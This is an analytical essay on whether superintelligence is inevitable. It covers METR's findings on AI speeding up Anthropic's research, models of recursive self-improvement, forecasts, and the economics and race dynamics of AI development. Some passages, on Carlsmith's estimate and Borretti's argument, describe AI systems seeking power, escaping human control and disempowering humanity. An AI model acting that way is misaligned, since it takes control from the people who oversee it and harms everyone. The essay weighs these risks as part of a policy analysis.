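Anthropic based the estimate on internal records such as Slack messages and had its own models do the rating. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate AI's work, and that no standard method exists. The figure is also weak evidence of how much AI speeds up research, because if AI takes over the easiest quarter of the work, the harder tasks that remain may still limit progress.

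METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied how quickly Anthropic's models were improving. Its researchers worked with the company's internal data from August to October 2026 and interviewed about 15 staff. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), they concluded that the models were improving at about twice their earlier rate, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. They were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and attributed roughly 80% of the current speed-up to AI. Anthropic's researchers mostly used AI as an assistant. In a response reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish noted METR's conclusion that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

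This is the best public evidence that recursive self-improvement has started, but outsiders can check little of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence its researchers had found most informative. METR also warns that the index behind the main figure may overstate the gain because its tasks are easy to check.

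Staff using the newest internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, with good reason. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* describes a 2025 trial in which METR randomly allowed or forbade AI tools on 246 programming tasks. The 16 developers thought the tools had made them 20% faster, but they took 19% longer with them. The tools have improved greatly since then, but people may still misjudge how much time they save just as badly.

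### A simple model of self-improvement

A short equation shows when self-improvement speeds up and when it runs down. Let A be the quality of AI software, meaning how much it can achieve with a given amount of compute, and let R be research effort. Then

growth rate of A = R^λ × A^(−β)

The exponent λ measures how strongly the growth rate responds to extra effort. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the growth rate. If λ is 0.5, perhaps because researchers duplicate one another's work, doubling the effort raises the growth rate by only 41%. The exponent β measures how much harder it becomes to find further improvements as the software gets better.

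While people do the research, R grows only as fast as companies can hire. Growth in A then settles at λ/β times the growth in R, because extra effort has to make up for the increasing difficulty. Researchers can therefore estimate λ/β from history. If software quality doubled twelve times while research effort doubled ten times, the ratio is about 1.2.

When AI does the research, better software means more and better researchers. If R is proportional to A, then A^λ replaces R^λ and the equation becomes

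growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ−β)

So growth speeds up if λ is greater than β and slows down if it is smaller. The table shows A's growth over ten doublings, which make it about a thousand times better, if it starts at a pace of one doubling every six months.

| λ | β | Growth rate after ten doublings | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.5 | half the starting rate | 7.2 years |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | the starting rate | 5 years |
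| 0.6 | 0.5 | twice the starting rate | 3.6 years |

In the last row, A would become infinite after about seven years. That is physically impossible, so the equation must stop applying before then. But the three cases are similar at first, and software still becomes a thousand times better when λ is slightly below β, only more slowly. Superintelligence therefore does not require a runaway "intelligence explosion", and evidence against an explosion mainly changes the expected date.

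The equation also takes R as given. If developers stopped the research, R would be zero and so would growth. Even when AI does all the research, people still pay for the electricity and own the data centers, at least until they lose control of them. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) says that AI that designs its own successor "is not inevitable", but could arrive sooner than most institutions are ready for.

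Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of the research organization Forethought estimated λ/β in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025). Their central estimate was about 1.2, with a plausible range from 0.4 to 3.6. That makes acceleration slightly more likely than not, but the range includes both a slowdown and a very sharp explosion.

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) concludes from METR's findings that better models increased useful research labour much more than expected, and that each unit of research effort seems to have produced slightly more progress than expected. Davidson is now much more confident that AI will soon do all AI research, but only moderately more confident that an intelligence explosion would follow, which Davidson calls "far from inevitable". Even without an explosion, Davidson expects full automation to make progress two to three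 times faster.

### Would compute hold it back?

Researchers also need computers to test their ideas, and faster AI does not create more computers. O’Shei (2026), in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits*, argues that AI can write and debug an experiment in hours instead of days, but that the experiment still needs time on a cluster, electricity and clean data. If so, writing experiments faster would just make them wait longer for a cluster.

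The model can include this by splitting R into labour L and compute for experiments C:

R = L^α × C^(1−α)

Here α is labour's share of the work. If AI supplies the labour and compute stays fixed, R grows only as fast as A^α, so growth speeds up only if αλ exceeds β. If labour and compute matter equally, α is one half and λ/β has to exceed 2. A ratio of 1.2, measured while labour and compute were growing together, would not be enough. Companies keep buying chips, so compute would not stay fixed, but the speed of the feedback loop would then depend partly on how fast people build factories and power stations.

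Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the report, used a similar model to estimate how much AI must be helping Anthropic's researchers. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) starts with the doubling of overall progress, which comes partly from better software and partly from more training compute. If each normally contributes half, and the compute half has not sped up, software has to improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra allows for a software speedup of two to three times. If labour and compute are equally important, labour has to increase by the square of that speedup, or four to nine times. Cotra settles on about ten times because the easiest discoveries have already been made, so some further increase in labour is needed.

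This is close to the 12 times that staff reported, but the agreement proves little because the staff estimates are unreliable and Cotra's figure depends heavily on labour's share. If labour accounted for only a third, the calculation would use the cube instead of the square, giving eight to 27 times. Cotra says that a naive extrapolation of compounding progress leads to superintelligence within a year. It is naive partly because it assumes that compute won't become a tighter constraint.

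METR's result rules out the strictest version of the compute objection. If experiments already strictly limited progress, extra labour would have made no difference, but Anthropic roughly doubled its pace without faster growth in compute. Davidson thinks the limit may still start to matter later, and has always found this version of the objection more plausible. Some new algorithms may also work only at larger scales, so researchers could not discover them without larger training runs.

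Thomas Kwa, also of METR, makes a related argument that writing much more code need not speed up research to the same degree. If programming takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it instant, but the other half takes as long as before, the researcher finishes only twice as fast. Researchers could use the free time to try more ideas, but they would presumably have tried the most promising ones anyway.

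METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data over the next 12 months. But Infobae reports that METR's researchers changed their minds about possible bottlenecks several times during the assessment and were not confident in the conclusion. The public cannot examine their reasoning because, as Zvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks. Compute therefore remains the most serious technical reason to expect slower progress than the most dramatic forecasts predict, but its supply is still growing, so it is not a reason to expect no superintelligence at all.

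### Thorstad's case for diminishing returns

The philosopher David Thorstad makes a more general case against runaway growth in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He argues that such growth would be extraordinary, so the claim that it will happen needs strong evidence, and that Chalmers and Bostrom, whose arguments he mainly addresses, do not provide it.

One of Thorstad's reasons is that good ideas become harder to find. Bloom, Jones and colleagues showed in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that doubling the density of computer chips every two years now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. If AI research is similar, machines might have to get much cleverer just to keep progress steady.

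The argument needs β to exceed λ, but the growing difficulty of improving chips shows only that β is above zero. Over the roughly four decades the study covers, chip density doubled about 21 times, while research effort doubled just over four times. That gives a λ/β of about 5, far above the threshold of 1. If better chips had directly produced more chip researchers, progress would have accelerated enormously. Returns to research may well be lower in software than in chips, but chips, the most famous example of ideas getting harder to find, are a poor example of returns too weak for an explosion.

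Thorstad also argues that intelligence may grow far more slowly than the resources behind it. Chess programs, for example, have needed exponentially more computing power to gain rating points at a steady rate. A thousandfold improvement in A might then produce only a modest gain in what AI can do.

This argument is stronger, because intelligence has no natural unit, so nobody can say how much a given improvement in software adds to it. But steady gains can still be large. Under the usual rating system, a chess player who gains 400 points becomes a ten-to-one favourite against former equals. Chess programs gained points steadily for decades and eventually became much better than every human. If AI's research ability grows similarly, there may never be an intelligence explosion, but AI could still surpass the best scientists.

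Finally, Thorstad points out that a process with many parts moves at the speed of its slowest part, and that physical resources limit every kind of growth. These are good reasons to doubt that machines will improve without end, but superintelligence does not require endless improvement, and physical limits probably leave plenty of room above the human level. Thorstad's case is strongest against predictions that superintelligence will arrive soon. If returns diminish quickly, it may take decades, which would give governments time to decide whether they want it.

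### What forecasters expect

People who run AI companies give some of the earliest dates. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, expects AGI within two to three years, as The Free Press Journal reported in *'It's Soon'* (October 2026). Shane Legg, another DeepMind founder, uses a lower bar called "Minimal AGI", which requires only the abilities that people typically have. In November he put the chance of reaching it before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). Neither forecast is about superintelligence. Both men have seen unreleased work, and both have a stake in investors believing that AGI is close.

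The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, became known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives in that year. The group's main milestone is now a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the best human researchers without AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect this in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". Zvi disagrees slightly in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, putting the chance somewhat under 50%, and adds that a coordinated slowdown would push the dates back.

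The group's forecasts have changed a great deal in one year. In December 2025 the group used a new model to push its forecast for superintelligence back to 2034, because progress had been slower than in the scenario, according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*. Its next revisions were toward earlier dates. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) brought forward Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that could replace a company's human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August Kokotajlo, the most bullish member, gave a superhuman researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The move to 2027 followed METR's report.

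These forecasts concern different milestones, so the changes are slightly smaller than they look. Forecasters should revise their estimates when they learn something new, but forecasts that shift by years within months cannot support the claim that superintelligence will arrive by a particular date whatever anyone does. Progress has also been both faster and slower than forecasters expected. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, found no very large jumps in that year's progress, and later expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

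Surveys cover more people and tend to be less dramatic. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began questioning a panel of more than 300 experts on AI. On average they gave a 23% chance to a "rapid" scenario for 2030, in which AI writes prize-worthy novels, outcompetes any human software engineer and does years of research in days or weeks. They gave a 28% chance to a slow scenario, in which AI remains a helpful assistant. In another 2025 survey, by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% of 475 respondents thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Both surveys came before the results of 2026, and many respondents would probably answer differently now.

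### What the largest survey assumed

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports the best-known survey, in which AI Impacts questioned 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals. The survey, conducted in late 2023, asked when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The researchers' combined forecast was a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. In a similar survey a year earlier, the 50% date was 2060.

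Other researchers in the same survey estimated when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Their 50% date was 2116. Since occupations are made up of tasks, the two dates should be close, but they are 69 years apart. The wording of the question clearly affects the answers a great deal, and experts in building AI may not be good at predicting its progress.

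The most important part of the survey for the inevitability argument is its instruction to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". Respondents were also told to consider only whether the machines were feasible, not whether anyone would adopt them. A war that destroyed the world's chip factories would count as a major negative disruption. A worldwide ban on advanced AI research probably would too, although some respondents may not have considered it negative.

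The survey estimates how likely the technology is if research continues. An overall forecast must also account for the chance that it doesn't. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 30% chance of a major disruption by 2047, and that a disruption would cut the chance of high-level machine intelligence by that date from 50% to 10%. The overall chance is then 0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 10%, or 38%. Even this would only be a prediction of what people will do. It would not establish inevitability, because the survey's instruction excluded any choice to stop. The AI Futures Project also excludes that choice by assuming no deliberate slowdown.

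The survey is still evidence that many researchers expect a technical route to exist, which supports the argument's second premise. People are wrong to cite the same figures for the fifth premise, that no one can stop all the developers.

### Carlsmith's decomposition

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave separate probabilities to the technical and human questions. His report considers AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, engineering, strategy or persuasion. The systems must also make and carry out plans, and understand the world well enough to see how gaining power would affect those plans. This is a lower standard than superintelligence, since a system could meet it without being better than people at almost everything.

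Carlsmith put the chance that building such systems would be possible and affordable by 2070 at 65%. If it was, the chance of strong incentives to build and deploy them was 80%. Together these give

0.65 × 0.80 = 0.52

or 52%. Four more conditional steps lead from there to catastrophe. Carlsmith gave 40% to the chance that safe systems would be much harder to build than dangerous ones that were still attractive to deploy, and 65% to the chance that some deployed systems would then seek power in harmful ways. The chance that this would end with humanity permanently disempowered was 40%, and the chance that such an outcome would be an existential catastrophe was 95%. Multiplying all six numbers gives about 5%. Carlsmith raised the total to more than 10% in 2022.

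The 65% has probably changed the most since then. In 2021 it seemed reasonable to doubt that anyone could build such systems within half a century, and now well-informed forecasters argue about whether it will take one year or ten. If the figure rose to 95% and the 80% stayed the same, the product would be 76%, and the remaining doubt would be almost entirely about incentives.

The 80% is harder to update, partly because developers have started to say publicly that moving fast has downsides. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI could outpace people's ability to control it, and that companies should slow down. Yet OpenAI is still working towards an AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express (*How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*).

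Carlsmith's 52% is the chance that the systems will be feasible and that people will have strong incentives to build and deploy them. People often mistakenly quote it as the chance that someone will build them. People sometimes resist strong incentives, and he gave no separate probability for a decision to hold back.

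## How large the payoffs are and who would receive them

The strong incentives in Carlsmith's estimate come largely from the money that advanced AI could make. The inevitability argument's third premise is that these payoffs are enormous. They probably are, but any one builder might receive little of the total, and the total might not be worth the risk to everyone else.

### Estimating the prize

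The world produced goods and services worth $118 trillion last year, according to the World Bank figure in Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. If we assume, as a round number, that half of this pays for human work, then AI that did a tenth of that work at negligible cost would save $5.9 trillion a year.

The savings would continue for years, but money next year is worth less than money now. At a discount rate r, a payment of V every year forever has a present value of V / r. At 5%, $5.9 trillion a year is worth $118 trillion today.

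| Share of human work automated | Value per year | Present value at 5% | Present value at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $5.9 trillion | $118 trillion | $59 trillion |
| 50% | $29.5 trillion | $590 trillion | $295 trillion |
| 100% | $59 trillion | $1,180 trillion | $590 trillion |

These figures assume that the savings start immediately. A ten-year delay would reduce the values in the 5% column by 39% and those in the 10% column by 61%. The figures also assume that world output stays the same, although cheap artificial workers would presumably produce more than the people they replaced.

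The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives a much larger estimate in the talk *AI: What If We Succeed?*, putting the minimum cash value of AGI at around $15 quadrillion. At a 5% discount rate, that equals an extra $750 trillion a year, more than six times what the world now produces. Replacing today's workers would be worth far less, so AGI would have to make the world much richer. The United States produces about $30 trillion a year with roughly 4% of the world's people. If everyone produced as much as Americans do, world output would rise by about $600 trillion a year, which has a present value of $12 quadrillion. Russell's figure is therefore reasonable if AGI can soon bring the whole world up to American levels of output.

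In August 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that Anthropic would tell investors its total addressable market was worth more than $30 trillion. Fortune's *Anthropic wants investors to believe its market is worth $30 trillion* (2026) defines that term as the yearly revenue a company would have if it captured every possible sale. In its October prospectus, Anthropic gave no explicit figure for its market but valued the work of the world's knowledge workers at more than $40 trillion a year, according to Hindustan Times' *See How Anthropic Arrived at Its Mind-Boggling $40 Trillion Market Opportunity*.

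Neither number is a sales forecast. The $40 trillion is what the work is worth when people do it, and customers would pay far less if AI made it cheap. Asianet Newsable's *Forget SpaceX's TAM* reports that Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, said a similar estimate by SpaceX of its AI market was "reaching the end of what's plausible and pushing beyond". The prospectus also cites a forecast by the research firm IDC that AI will have a cumulative economic impact of $22.5 trillion by 2031, about a fifth of one year's world output. Anthropic thinks IDC's forecast may be too low.

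### Explosive growth and its limits

In most economic models, growth stays slow because people are scarce. A company can buy more machines, but each new machine adds less if nobody is free to run it. If AI can do the workers' jobs, the company can buy more labor too. If every $100 of computers and robots produces $40 a year after upkeep, and the owners reinvest half of that, the stock of computers and robots grows by 20% a year and doubles in less than four years.

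In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) distinguishes between AI helping to make goods and AI helping to make ideas. New ideas raise the output of every machine, so growth can speed up, much as AI research does in the model of self-improvement. In the most extreme versions, consumption becomes infinite within a finite time. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) lists several economists who have explored such models, including William Nordhaus. US income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, so even 10% a year would be extraordinary.

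One objection is that bottlenecks could limit the whole economy, as they could limit AI research. Suppose that everything people buy requires a fixed mixture of tasks, and that AI makes a share s of the work free. The workers it replaces can move to the remaining tasks, so output rises by a factor of

1 / (1 − s)

Automating half of the work doubles output, automating 90% multiplies it by ten, and 99% by a hundred. Each is a one-time increase, after which growth depends on how fast people can improve the remaining tasks. If knowledge work is worth $40 trillion and all human work is worth $59 trillion, automating only the knowledge work would roughly triple output. That would be the largest economic change in history, but far less than Russell's estimate requires.

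The formula is too strict, because people can buy more of whatever becomes cheap and less of what stays expensive. A superintelligence might also design robots to do the physical work. But robots need factories, materials and energy, so the objection is a good reason to expect slower growth than the simplest models predict, particularly at first.

The other objection is that businesses are slow to adopt new technology. Jones cites work by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggesting that growth could even slow at first while organizations reorganize, as happened with electricity. Sam Altman has said that AI companies were "too ambitious on timelines" and that society will adapt more slowly, according to Asianet Newsable. Even if the world eventually gets just as rich, a 20-year delay reduces the present value of the payoff to investors by 62% at a 5% discount rate and by 85% at 10%.

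### The money already following the prize

Anthropic's revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). It still had an operating loss of $567 million, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion and an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the same quarter (Jin, *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion*).

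Spending on data centers and equipment is much larger. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta expect to make capital investments of $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). That is about 0.6% of world output, though not all of it is for AI. The spending has started to strain even these companies. In the third quarter of 2025, Google, Meta and Amazon together had $36.4 billion left after their investments. A year later they were short by $45.2 billion, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. After these quarterly results, the market value of the largest technology companies fell by almost $900 billion.

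In November, Anthropic raised $81 billion in the largest stock market listing ever, as The Irish Times' *Anthropic shares jump 17% after record Wall Street listing* (2026) reports. The first day's closing price valued the company at $1.3 trillion, or about $2 trillion including shares promised to employees, according to *Anthropic's blockbuster debut tests Wall Street's faith in AI boom* (2026).

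Even $2 trillion is about 1/7,500 of Russell's $15 quadrillion. Investors must think that AGI is unlikely or distant, or that Anthropic would keep very little of its value. They don't need to believe in AGI at all to justify the price. A report on the stock exchange Euronext's website attributes the valuation to a forecast of $190 billion to $200 billion in revenue for Anthropic in 2028, which is about half a percent of the $40 trillion. Investors who hope only for a very large but ordinary software business can therefore fund a good deal of progress towards superintelligence.

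### What one builder could keep

Suppose a company pays $100 for a piece of work that AI can do for $5. If only one developer sells that AI, it might charge $60 and make $55. If two developers sell equally good AI, each will undercut the other until the price is close to $5. The AI is equally useful either way, but with two developers the customers receive nearly all of the benefit.

Price cuts and discounts already cost Anthropic about $600 million in revenue between the second and third quarters, according to Nolan, and OpenAI has also cut its prices to win customers. Suppliers take a large share of the money too. Anthropic has committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing, and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* lists commitments of $161 billion to Broadcom, $121 billion to Google and $110 billion to Amazon. Google and Amazon are also among Anthropic's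 largest shareholders, so they profit as both suppliers and investors.

This causes some trouble for the inevitability argument, which relies on both enormous payoffs and many rivals, because each rival can expect to keep less as their number grows. A defender could reply that the first to build superintelligence might get so far ahead that nobody could compete on price. Anthropic seems to take this possibility seriously. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi describes self-improving AI as the company's core business plan and reports its claim that it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. A winner's advantage over its rivals matters even more when the rivals are states.

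The payoff to a builder also differs from the payoff to society. If AI does a job for $5 that used to pay someone $100, the customers and the AI company together gain $95, but the worker loses $100. Society gains only to the extent that the worker produces something else or enjoys the free time. The value of automated work is therefore partly a transfer from workers to everyone else, and estimates such as the $40 trillion do not separate this transfer from the net gain to society.

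The developer would also bear very little of the harm from any catastrophe. Jones uses a typical value of $10 million for an American life, which economists derive from what people will pay to reduce small risks of death. At that value, a 1% chance of killing all 340 million Americans costs them $34 trillion, more than a year of US output, excluding the rest of the world. Because this cost doesn't appear in the developer's accounts, its owners could make $2 trillion from a project whose risks to the public far outweigh its benefits. The only lives they would personally stand to lose are their own and those of people they care about.

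A private payoff this far out of line with the public interest is a strong reason to expect companies to build superintelligence if nobody stops them. But Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that although new technologies develop where there is money to be made, regulations shape market incentives by rewarding some uses and punishing others. If developers had to insure against the harm they might cause, or could not legally sell systems above some level of ability, superintelligence would be worth much less to them. The size of the payoff therefore doesn't show that governments are powerless, because they can change it.

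### Each step has to pay

Developers cannot sell superintelligence before it exists, so they need another source of money to train and run each of the models that lead up to it. They could run out of money before they get there, even if superintelligence would be worth quadrillions.

As an invented example, suppose each generation of AI costs three times as much as the last but brings in only twice the revenue.

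| Generation | Cost | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 billion | $20 billion |
| 2 | $30 billion | $40 billion |
| 3 | $90 billion | $80 billion |
| 4 | $270 billion | $160 billion |

The first two generations make a profit, and the third makes a small loss. By the fourth, the developer needs $110 billion from people who believe that a later generation will repay them. If they stop believing this, development slows or stops, even though superintelligence is no less feasible or valuable than before.

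The steps toward superintelligence have paid well enough so far. Anthropic had an adjusted margin of 15% in the third quarter, excluding stock-based pay and charges for charitable donations. According to The Irish Times, it had about $230 billion in cash after its listing. Only about $70 billion of its spending commitments are due within a year, so it could survive one or two disappointing models. Investors will also support a developer that loses more than it earns, at least for a while, as they have with OpenAI.

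Better algorithms make a given level of ability cheaper, so costs need not keep tripling. A government might also fund a step for military reasons when no investor would. The need for each step to be profitable is therefore a weak reason to think superintelligence will never arrive. It is a better reason to doubt that superintelligence is inevitable within five or ten years, because a loss of confidence in financial markets could cause an unintended delay of that length.

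### Is the prize worth the risk?

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (American Economic Review: Insights, 2024), Jones asks how much risk of extinction a society should accept to get richer. He starts from what people will pay for longer life. A year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000, roughly six times the $40,000 or so that the average person consumes in a year.

A single choice shows how his reasoning works. Suppose that AI will either multiply everyone's income by ten or, with probability δ, kill everyone. Let c be consumption, with today's level equal to 1, and let u(c) be how good a year of life is at that level, with death counting as zero. Economists often assume logarithmic utility, in which each doubling of income adds the same amount to wellbeing:

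u(c) = 6 + ln c

A year of life today is then worth 6, and a year at ten times the income is worth 6 + 2.3, or 8.3. The gamble is worth taking only if

(1 − δ) × 8.3 > 6

so the risk of extinction must be below about 28%.

Many economists think that extra income loses its value faster than this. Their usual measure is relative risk aversion, which is 1 for logarithmic utility. If it is 2, the formula becomes

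u(c) = 7 − 1/c

Today's life is still worth 6, and a year of life is still worth six years' consumption. But a tenfold increase in income raises u only to 6.9, so the highest acceptable risk of extinction is 1 − 6/6.9, or about 13%. Since u can never exceed 7, the acceptable risk can never exceed 1 − 6/7, or about 14%, however rich people become.

Jones's own models also consider how long society should run AI. In one, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% risk of extinction each year. With logarithmic utility, society should run the AI for 40 years. By then, people would be 55 times richer if they survived, but the chance of extinction along the way would be one in three. If the risk is 2% a year, society should not run it at all. With risk aversion of 2 and a yearly risk of 1%, it should stop after four and a half years. Jones says these risk figures are made up, and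 the results depend so heavily on them that nobody should treat any single answer as policy.

A second model compares taking a one-time risk to get advanced AI with continuing without it. If risk aversion is 2, the highest acceptable risk is about 5% when AI produces growth of 10% a year, and 7% when it makes consumption infinite immediately. Both limits are lower than the 14% in the single choice because people who refuse the risk still get 2% richer each year. Carlsmith's revised estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe, more than 10%, is above both limits, so on these assumptions society should not take the risk.

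Jones finds an important exception when AI also halves death rates, so that people live for 200 years on average instead of 100. The acceptable risk with 10% growth then rises from 5% to 29%. Extra wealth matters less as people get richer, but extra years of life directly offset the chance of being killed by AI, so the case for taking large risks depends much more on medical advances than on economic growth.

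Risk aversion above 1 also means that the rich should be more cautious than the poor, because they have more to lose and gain less from extra income. By this reasoning, the billionaires who run AI companies should be among the most careful people. If they are not, they may be hoping for something other than consumption, such as longer lives or a place in history, or think the risk is small.

Jones's models treat a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. He notes that many people think extinction is worse than that, which would lower the acceptable risk. The models also leave out the option of waiting until AI is safer. Tom Houlden explored this option in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*. A correction in August 2025 reported that pausing is optimal in some cases where the original results had not shown it to be.

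### Bostrom on the cost of delay

Waiting also has a downside. In Astronomical Waste (2003), Nick Bostrom estimated how many people might ever live and argued that, if humanity could settle other galaxies, every second of delay would prevent a vast number of possible lives. He still concluded that safety matters more than speed. The universe will remain habitable for billions of years, and one percent of a billion years is ten million years, so a delay of ten million years would be worth accepting if it reduced the risk of losing the whole future by one percentage point.

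Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only people who are alive now. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone else will follow unless medicine improves enormously. Bostrom therefore compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal disease, and rejects the common comparison to Russian roulette. He assumes that people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence. With it, they might keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch kills everyone with probability x, launching increases life expectancy when

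(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below about 97%.

This extreme conclusion depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%. The conclusion also depends on valuing a year of life in the distant future as much as next year. With a discount rate of 3% a year, which Bostrom uses elsewhere in the paper, the present value of the 40 years is about 18 years and that of the 1,400 is about 33, so the limit falls from 97% to 44%.

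Bostrom then considers letting people wait while researchers make AI safer. In a simplified version of his calculation, people have 40 years left on average, so about 2.5% of them die each year. The chance of catastrophe starts at 50%, and safety research reduces it each year by a tenth of its current level. The first year of waiting lowers the risk by 5 percentage points, which outweighs the 1.25 points lost to deaths that year (2.5% of people, each with a 50% chance of surviving the launch). Waiting remains worthwhile until the risk falls to about 20%, after around nine years. If research reduced the risk by only 2% of its current level each year, the first year of waiting would gain 1 point and lose 1.25, so these people would do better to launch at once.

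Bostrom finds that the best delay is less than ten years in most of the cases he considers. He favours moving quickly until AGI is ready, then pausing for months or a few years before deploying it fully, because researchers can learn the most about safety when they can study the real system. He also warns that a badly organized pause could do more harm than good. People who are old, ill or poor should generally want an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable.

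The philosophical objection is that people care about more than how long they will live. They want their children to have good lives, and they may want humanity to continue. In the LessWrong discussion, Bostrom agrees that concern for children favours waiting longer, but replies that concern for parents favours a shorter wait. He presents the focus on existing people as one part of a fuller moral view, and his introduction there warns that the paper leaves out factors that matter to the overall decision. Anyone who gives even modest weight to future generations has a reason to wait much longer, as Bostrom's own 2003 argument implies.

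The formula also treats a launch with a 97% chance of killing everyone the same as a launch certain to kill 97 of every 100 people, because both raise average life expectancy by about two years. Most people would consider the second launch mass murder, which suggests that average life expectancy is a poor guide to whether anyone may impose such a risk. Most people would also have no say in the launch of a superintelligence, whereas a patient chooses whether to have surgery.

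In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom treats Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. That description fits Bostrom's wish to reach AGI quickly better than it fits the pause he recommends afterwards. A more useful reply is that people might get longer lives some other way. Bostrom accepts that the best launch date could be considerably later if less general AI or ordinary research produced effective treatments for ageing. So his argument is strongest if only superintelligence can defeat ageing, and nobody knows whether that is true.

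### A prize lost with control

Borretti compares the economic argument for inevitability to asking people not to pick up a trillion-dollar bill off the ground, and objects that we would not get to keep the money. Superintelligent machines might expand the economy enormously, but if humans lose control of them, the machines will use that economy for their own purposes, and people will own none of the $15 quadrillion.

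Borretti thinks most people would lose out even if someone controlled the AI. Once AI does every job better than humans, a government could tax the AI companies and pay everyone an income. But such a government would no longer need its citizens to work, and with AI to watch them it would have little reason to fear a revolt, so it could stop paying. Laws and voters protect pensioners, who already live on money they aren't currently earning, but Borretti doubts that any law would last once the whole population had lost its economic power. This seems too pessimistic about a wealthy democracy that prepares in time, but it is a serious worry about a dictatorship or a company that controls a superintelligence on its own.

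The more likely people are to lose control, the more the objection reduces the prize. Borretti writes as if loss of control were nearly certain, in which case even a completely selfish developer would have no reason to build superintelligence. If the risk were 5%, the builder would still expect to keep most of what it could capture. The prize that builders expect is therefore what drives development, and a developer who wrongly believes it can control a superintelligence has as much incentive to build one as a developer who is right.

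## Why rivals race and when they would stop

The argument that someone else will build superintelligence anyway assumes that rivals would keep going regardless of what any one developer did. They might not, because a catastrophe could ruin them all.

### One abstention among many

If each of n developers builds superintelligence with probability p, and they all decide independently, the chance that at least one builds it is

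1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With five developers and a p of 10%, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 41%. If one of them gives up superintelligence for good, the chance falls to 34%, because its choice matters only when it would have gone ahead and the other four would not. One developer's abstention makes even less difference when there are more developers. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2020 study that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. If each had a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 50%, and closing one programme would lower it by half a percentage point.

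Hardly any of those 72 could afford to train a frontier model, though. The few developers that can are mostly in the United States and China, so two governments have a great deal of influence over them. Suppose these governments decide for all five developers, and each government has a 10% chance of allowing superintelligence. Every developer still has a 10% chance of building it, but the chance that anyone does is now 19% instead of 41%. If a treaty bound everyone to a single decision, the chance would be 10%.

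Developers also react to one another. If one of the five stops, and this lowers each of the others' chances of building superintelligence from 10% to 4%, the chance that at least one builds it falls from 41% to 15%. If one instead announces a sprint, and fear of losing raises every developer's chance to 20%, the total rises to 67%. The formula therefore describes a world of many small, isolated projects much better than the present one.

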